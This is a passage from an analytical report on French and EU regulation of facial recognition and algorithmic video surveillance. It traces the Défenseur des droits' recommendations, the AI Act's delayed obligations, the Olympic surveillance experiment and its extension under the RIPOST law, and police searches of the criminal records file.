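| Rights checks in large State computer contracts | The same assessment for high-risk systems, whatever the price | Partly met |
| Independent audit of assessment systems | Outside audit for most, unless the company fully applies official standards | Partly met |
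| Monitoring after deployment | Monitoring by the provider and reports of serious incidents | Met |

Most of these controls do not apply yet. The bans in Article 5 that concern biometrics have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. For biometric and recruitment systems, they now begin on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include Article 26(10), so the Act's limits on searching recordings are delayed too.

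The amendments did make it easier to test for bias. A new Article 4a allows developers and operators to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Défenseur des droits wanted companies to check whether their error rates differ between ethnic groups, which is very hard to do without such data.

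### Did the report influence the AI Act?

The similarities between the report and the Act are weak evidence that the report influenced the Act, because much of what they share is older than the report. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included prior authorisation, monitoring after sale and a restricted ban on live identification. The Défenseur des droits cited that proposal and encouraged French legislators to draw on it, so on these points the Commission influenced the report.

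The bans on emotion recognition, sensitive categorisation and face scraping came later, during the negotiations. The joint opinion had already called for the first two, and the report had not asked for the third. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also explains the longer list without relying on the report. It credits the data protection bodies, the EU's Economic and Social Committee and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now, among others, with an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

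If the report influenced the law, it most likely did so on the fundamental rights assessment, which the Commission's draft did not contain. The Défenseur des droits had asked for assessments that looked beyond data protection, and in 2022 it and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, jointly called for non-discrimination to be at the centre of the draft. France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, also unanimously recommended in April 2022 that users of AI assess its impact on fundamental rights, according to a summary by ActuIA. The CNCDH also wanted to forbid remote identification in public except against serious and imminent threats, and emotion recognition except where it strengthened people's autonomy or rights. Proof that the Défenseur's report itself changed the text would require an amendment that cites it or a negotiator who remembers using it.

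### Ban or regulate

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) rejects safeguards, authorisations and any improvement to the legal framework, and demands an outright ban. It places facial recognition in a French history of measuring bodies to control people. In 1883 the Paris police official Alphonse Bertillon proposed identifying suspects by their body measurements. From 1912 the State made travelling people carry booklets with such measurements, and the Vichy government later imposed identity cards on all citizens. The group argues that facial recognition turns the face into a barcode and makes the identity check permanent. It also objects to using the technology to unlock phones and at airport gates, which it considers unnecessary and a way to get the technology accepted.

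French governments have repeatedly used identification against groups they distrusted. That history does not prove that legal limits must fail, and a complete ban has drawbacks. It would rule out using biometrics to search a station for an abducted child, and it would treat a template that never leaves its owner's phone the same as a police watchlist. The argument for a ban is stronger for street cameras, because once a city has installed the software, Parliament can widen its permitted uses without any new cameras. The Défenseur des droits recognised the danger that systems would be used for other purposes, which makes its fallback harder to defend than its proposed ban.

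In *Facial Recognition* (2020), the think tank Renaissance Numérique considered existing European law "relatively comprehensive" but badly applied. It said that regulators lacked money and staff, practice varied between countries, and courts could intervene only after someone with time and expertise had brought a case. It proposed European standards covering rights as well as technical performance, and wanted public buyers to require them, even for trials.

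The Défenseur des droits published its report a year after the think tank Renaissance Numérique published its study, and cited the think tank's work. The two disagree less than it seems. The Défenseur des droits accepted that many operators were simply breaking the law and that data protection authorities lacked resources. Renaissance Numérique left emotion recognition out of its study, so its favourable assessment of the law does not cover the systems where the Défenseur des droits found the clearest gap in the law.

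Events since then support the complaint about enforcement. Authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that nobody had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect, and that responsibility was scattered among many authorities. The European standards bodies also missed deadlines for standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of those for high-risk systems, on quality management. The EU cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

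## What happened to its recommendations in France?

The Défenseur des droits asked Parliament to extend the ban on facial recognition with drones to street and body cameras. Parliament has not done so, but it has not authorised police to identify people live in public either. It has allowed them to experiment with algorithmic video surveillance, software that searches camera images for events, such as an abandoned bag, without identifying anyone. Police also use facial recognition after the event, on a very large scale, by comparing photographs with their criminal records file.

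### The Senate's 30 proposals

The Senate's law committee published a report on biometric recognition in May 2022, ten months after the Défenseur des droits. Senators Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain presented their 30 proposals as a way to avoid a surveillance society. They wanted Parliament to ban social scoring, emotion analysis (except for health or research) and software that sorts people by ethnic origin, sex or sexual orientation. The Défenseur des droits did not ask for a legal ban on emotion analysis until 2023.

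The senators disagreed with the Défenseur des droits about live identification. They wanted to prohibit it in general, and without exception at demonstrations and around places of worship, but they also proposed a three-year experiment in which police could use it in a few grave cases, such as a terrorist threat. They argued that the technology was spreading without clear rules, and that a supervised trial would let Parliament judge from evidence which uses were worth keeping. But an experiment also requires the State to buy the equipment and train the staff, which makes it harder to stop.

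Daubresse and de Belenet turned the proposals into a bill. The Senate passed it in June 2023, but the National Assembly did not, so the experiment with live identification never began.

### The Olympic experiment

The government chose a more limited technology for the Paris Games. Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse images from CCTV and drones in real time at sporting, recreational and cultural events exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It also covered the surrounding streets and public transport. A decree listed eight things the software could look for:

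- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people in closed areas
- someone lying on the ground
- crowd surges
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The government argued that operators cannot watch thousands of screens at once, and that software could draw their attention to the right one. Article 10 excludes facial recognition, biometric identification and any use of biometric data. The software may only raise an alert, and police cannot base a decision about an individual on the alert alone.

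This exclusion gives the Défenseur des droits what it wanted for one type of software, though not for the cameras themselves. Opponents consider the distinction artificial. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes these programs as analysing people's behaviour to find "suspects". The software can detect some of the eight events, such as a fire, without analysing anyone's body. To detect a person on the ground, however, it has to analyse the position of a body, even if it never identifies the person.

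The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC, Dossier documentaire* (2023) collects the background to the Constitutional Council's review of Article 10. The Council upheld the article on 17 May 2023, partly because it bans facial recognition, on the one condition that the prefect, the State's local representative, must end an authorisation immediately once the risk that justified it has passed.

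The law required an evaluation, and an independent committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, delivered its findings in January 2025. Results varied greatly with the task and the place. The software detected people in closed areas fairly well but performed badly with abandoned objects. On the national railway's cameras, it raised 270 alerts for such objects, of which about 167 (62%) were false and only 21 were relevant. The rest were presumably real objects that gave no cause for concern.

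After a false alert of this kind, an operator usually spends a few seconds looking at a bench or a cleaner's bucket, which is much less serious than stopping the wrong person. The figures are therefore a poor measure of the danger to civil liberties. But they undermine the government's argument, because software that is wrong most of the time gives operators more to look at.

Supporters concluded that the trial had been too short. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee debate on the next Olympics bill, one deputy said that 2024 had shown there was too little time, particularly for algorithmic video surveillance, and she wanted preparations for the 2030 Winter Games to start earlier. Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for poor calibration, but it does not show that a longer trial would succeed.

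### From events to permanent sites

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it to 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck the amendment down on 24 April. La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council that the judges had found no link between the amendment and the original bill, though the Constitution requires at least an indirect one. The judges objected only to the procedure, not to the surveillance, so Parliament could try again with a more suitable bill.

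The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps extended the experiment only to 2027, more than two years before the Games that were supposed to justify it. An Assemblée nationale paper on the bill gives part of the security case, citing sabotage when the Olympic flame reached Marseille in 2024 and on several high-speed railway lines the night before the opening ceremony.

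Within months Parliament extended the experiment again, to 31 December 2030, through the RIPOST law, a wide-ranging act on everyday security. The law also allows the experiment in buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places are on the list. The provision is Article 50 of the law. It was Article 19 in the text that a joint committee of both houses agreed. The Assemblée nationale (2026) published that text with the record of its sitting of 21 July.

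The length of an authorisation depends on the place:

| Where the software is used | Maximum authorisation in the joint committee's text |
|---|---|
| Events, their surroundings and public transport | One month, renewable |
| Sites at risk because of exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Sites permanently at risk | As long as the authorisation for the cameras |
| Drones | As long as the authorisation for the drone cameras |

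La Quadrature du Net's summary of the law warns that three-month authorisations could become almost permanent through renewal. The joint committee's text allows even longer authorisations for permanently exposed sites. French CCTV authorisations can last five years, so the software could run at such a site until the experiment ends without renewal. However, the text requires the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met, in line with the Constitutional Council's 2023 ruling.

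The new text also widens the range of events covered. The 2023 law applied only to sporting, recreational and cultural events, but the new text adds "events" in general if their size or circumstances expose them to the same risks. That wording appears broad enough to include a political march. Opponents proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to keep the software out of political and trade union demonstrations, but the joint committee's version of the article contains no such exclusion. This change matters more than the new end date because the Défenseur des droits had written about fear of surveillance at protests.

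The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, also advises the government on bills. Its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* of March 2026 had warned that governments justify restrictive measures by exceptional circumstances or terrorism and later make them permanent or extend them in stages. It advised the government to review all such powers together, because their combined effect on freedom also matters. The warning concerned security legislation in general, but it fits algorithmic video surveillance well, which began as an experiment for one summer's Games and is now due to last more than seven years.

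The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net reports that Article 50 survived the ruling, decision 2026-915 DC. The provisions the Council struck down included rules allowing police officers to conceal their names in legal proceedings, which it found too imprecise in scope. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, had already asked for a new draft of those rules by 19 August, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026).

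Shops did not get the same permission. The deputy Paul Midy wanted to legalise software that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft, but the joint committee dropped his amendment. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops use such software anyway, although the CNIL and the Conseil d'État have found it unlawful.

### Is live identification legal?

France has not passed the law that the AI Act requires before police may identify people in real time. Article 10 of the 2023 law excludes biometric identification, and the RIPOST text amends other paragraphs of that article but not the exclusion. Police who used live facial recognition on a French street would therefore break EU law, even if they were looking for an abducted child.

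This is close to the result the Défenseur des droits wanted, but it is less secure than the ban it requested. If French law explicitly banned the technology, Parliament would have to repeal the ban, and defend doing so, before it could authorise the technology. At present, it only needs to add an authorisation to a future security bill.

Parliament has continued to prohibit facial recognition one device at a time. The joint committee's RIPOST text forbids using it to process data from number-plate readers or in cameras on motorway maintenance vehicles. The text also lets private security guards wear body cameras, but the article allowing this does not prohibit facial recognition. Data protection law still applies to the guards' cameras.

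### Searching the criminal records file

The French criminal records file (TAJ) holds records on people whom police have suspected of offences. Since 2012 the rules have allowed facial recognition on its photographs. An investigator can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a street camera, and receive a list of similar faces. A ban on facial recognition inside cameras would not necessarily prevent this, because the comparison happens after the event and on another computer.

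Police made roughly 600,000 such searches in 2021, according to the Senate report. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) puts the number at up to 1 million for 2024, citing the investigative outlet Disclose. The group also points out that people can end up in the file after a visit to a police station even if nobody prosecutes them. In 2024 the CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries over the file, partly because they had failed to update records after acquittals.

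Searching a large file also produces false candidates. Suppose the file holds 8 million photographs and the software wrongly matches one face in a million. Each search will then return about eight innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the file. An investigator has to rule them out, and the evidence from London suggests officers are not very good at this.

La Quadrature du Net considers the legal basis for these searches highly questionable, but it lost its main case. In April 2022 the Conseil d'État accepted the State's position that the tool was strictly necessary, because officers could not compare a picture with millions of records by hand. That argument is strong when an investigator has an image of a serious offender but no name, and much weaker when the person is present and can show the officer an identity card.

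### Identity checks by phone

Disclose reporter Ariane Lavrilleux found that officers were using facial recognition in that situation. In La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), she discusses her investigation into the tool on NEO, the work phones of police and gendarmes. It opens with Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom police stopped in central Marseille in April 2025. He said that officers pointed large phones at his group and photographed them. He did not have to show papers, and the officers left him alone once they saw that his immigration status was in order.

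One young man's account cannot establish how often this happens or which database the officers searched, but the legal objection does not depend on how common the practice is. In an ordinary identity check, French law lets people prove their identity by any means. Officers may photograph someone to establish their identity only as a last resort, if the person refuses to cooperate or gives clearly false details, and only with authorisation from a prosecutor or judge. The Conseil d'État's ruling on the criminal records file did not remove those conditions. If officers photograph people before asking for their papers, as Ahmed described, Lavrilleux is right to call the practice illegal.

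Police stop young men perceived as Black or Arab more often than other people, so when they use facial recognition during identity checks, they will also search these men's faces more often, however accurate the tool is.

### The protests of autumn 2026

In October 2026 a protest movement that began among high-school students spread to people angry about the cost of living, and there was rioting and looting on 17 October. La Quadrature du Net wrote that police could draw on street and shop cameras, drones and the thousands of videos protesters had posted, and could search the criminal records file for the faces in them. Many of the first protesters were still at school, so some of those faces probably belong to minors.

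According to Filankembo (2026), in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs*, police also used a video-analysis tool called Système V to look for looters. The tool can reportedly find a looter from a short written instruction and search thousands of hours of video very quickly. The rules of the Olympic experiment do not cover such a search because they concern live alerts about listed events. A search for someone's clothing may not involve biometric data, but it can lead police to the same person as a search for their face.

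The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, then announced that facial recognition would be used to identify participants in the movement, according to La Quadrature du Net. The group campaigns for a total ban, and its word "participants" may be broader than what he meant. RTL's *On ne vote pas quand on a pillé* (2026) describes measures aimed at rioters and looters, for whom he asked prosecutors to seek the loss of civic rights. The difference matters because looting is an offence and taking part in a lawful demonstration is not. Police use of facial recognition to find people merely because they had marched could hardly meet the test of strict necessity.

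Darmanin had been more cautious in October 2022, when, as interior minister, he told senators that he opposed facial recognition because he could not guarantee that the State would never use it against citizens. But he was speaking about street cameras at the Olympics, and police were already using facial recognition to search the criminal records file.

### The institution's part

In its opinion on the Olympics bill, the Défenseur des droits asked to help monitor the 2023 experiment and to receive the evaluation report along with Parliament and the CNIL. Left-wing deputies took up the second request in *Amendement n° 620* (Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2023). They firmly opposed the whole experiment and described the institution's involvement as a lesser evil.

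The National Assembly rejected the amendment, which would have added the Défenseur des droits to the recipients of the report on the experiment but given it no power over the experiment. The opposition deputies justified the amendment by quoting the institution's reference to its May 2020 work on discrimination by algorithms, and did not mention the 2021 biometrics report. The amendment is therefore evidence that the institution influenced these deputies, but not that the 2021 report did.

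The CNIL kept its established role in these debates. The morning after deputies discussed the extension in the 2030 Olympics bill, the law committee of the Assemblée nationale heard the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, on subjects including algorithmic video surveillance. Hearing from the CNIL suits questions about personal data, but the Défenseur des droits had argued that discrimination needed separate attention.

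President Macron proposed François-Noël Buffet as Défenseur des droits on 7 July 2026, according to the Élysée's *Proposition de nomination de François-Noël Buffet en qualité de Défenseur des droits* (2026). Parliament voted two weeks later, and Buffet replaced Hédon that month. RTL's *Sénateur LR, positions dénoncées par la gauche… Qui est François-Noël Buffet* (2026) reports that many associations and left-wing politicians objected to the choice.

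Buffet, a conservative senator from Les Républicains, chaired the Senate's law committee when it published the 2022 report, though three others wrote it. He was also a junior minister at the Interior Ministry in early 2025, when the government first tried to extend the Olympic experiment. Neither role proves that he personally favours live facial recognition. But the office-holder decides the institution's positions, so he could drop its call for a ban without asking Parliament.
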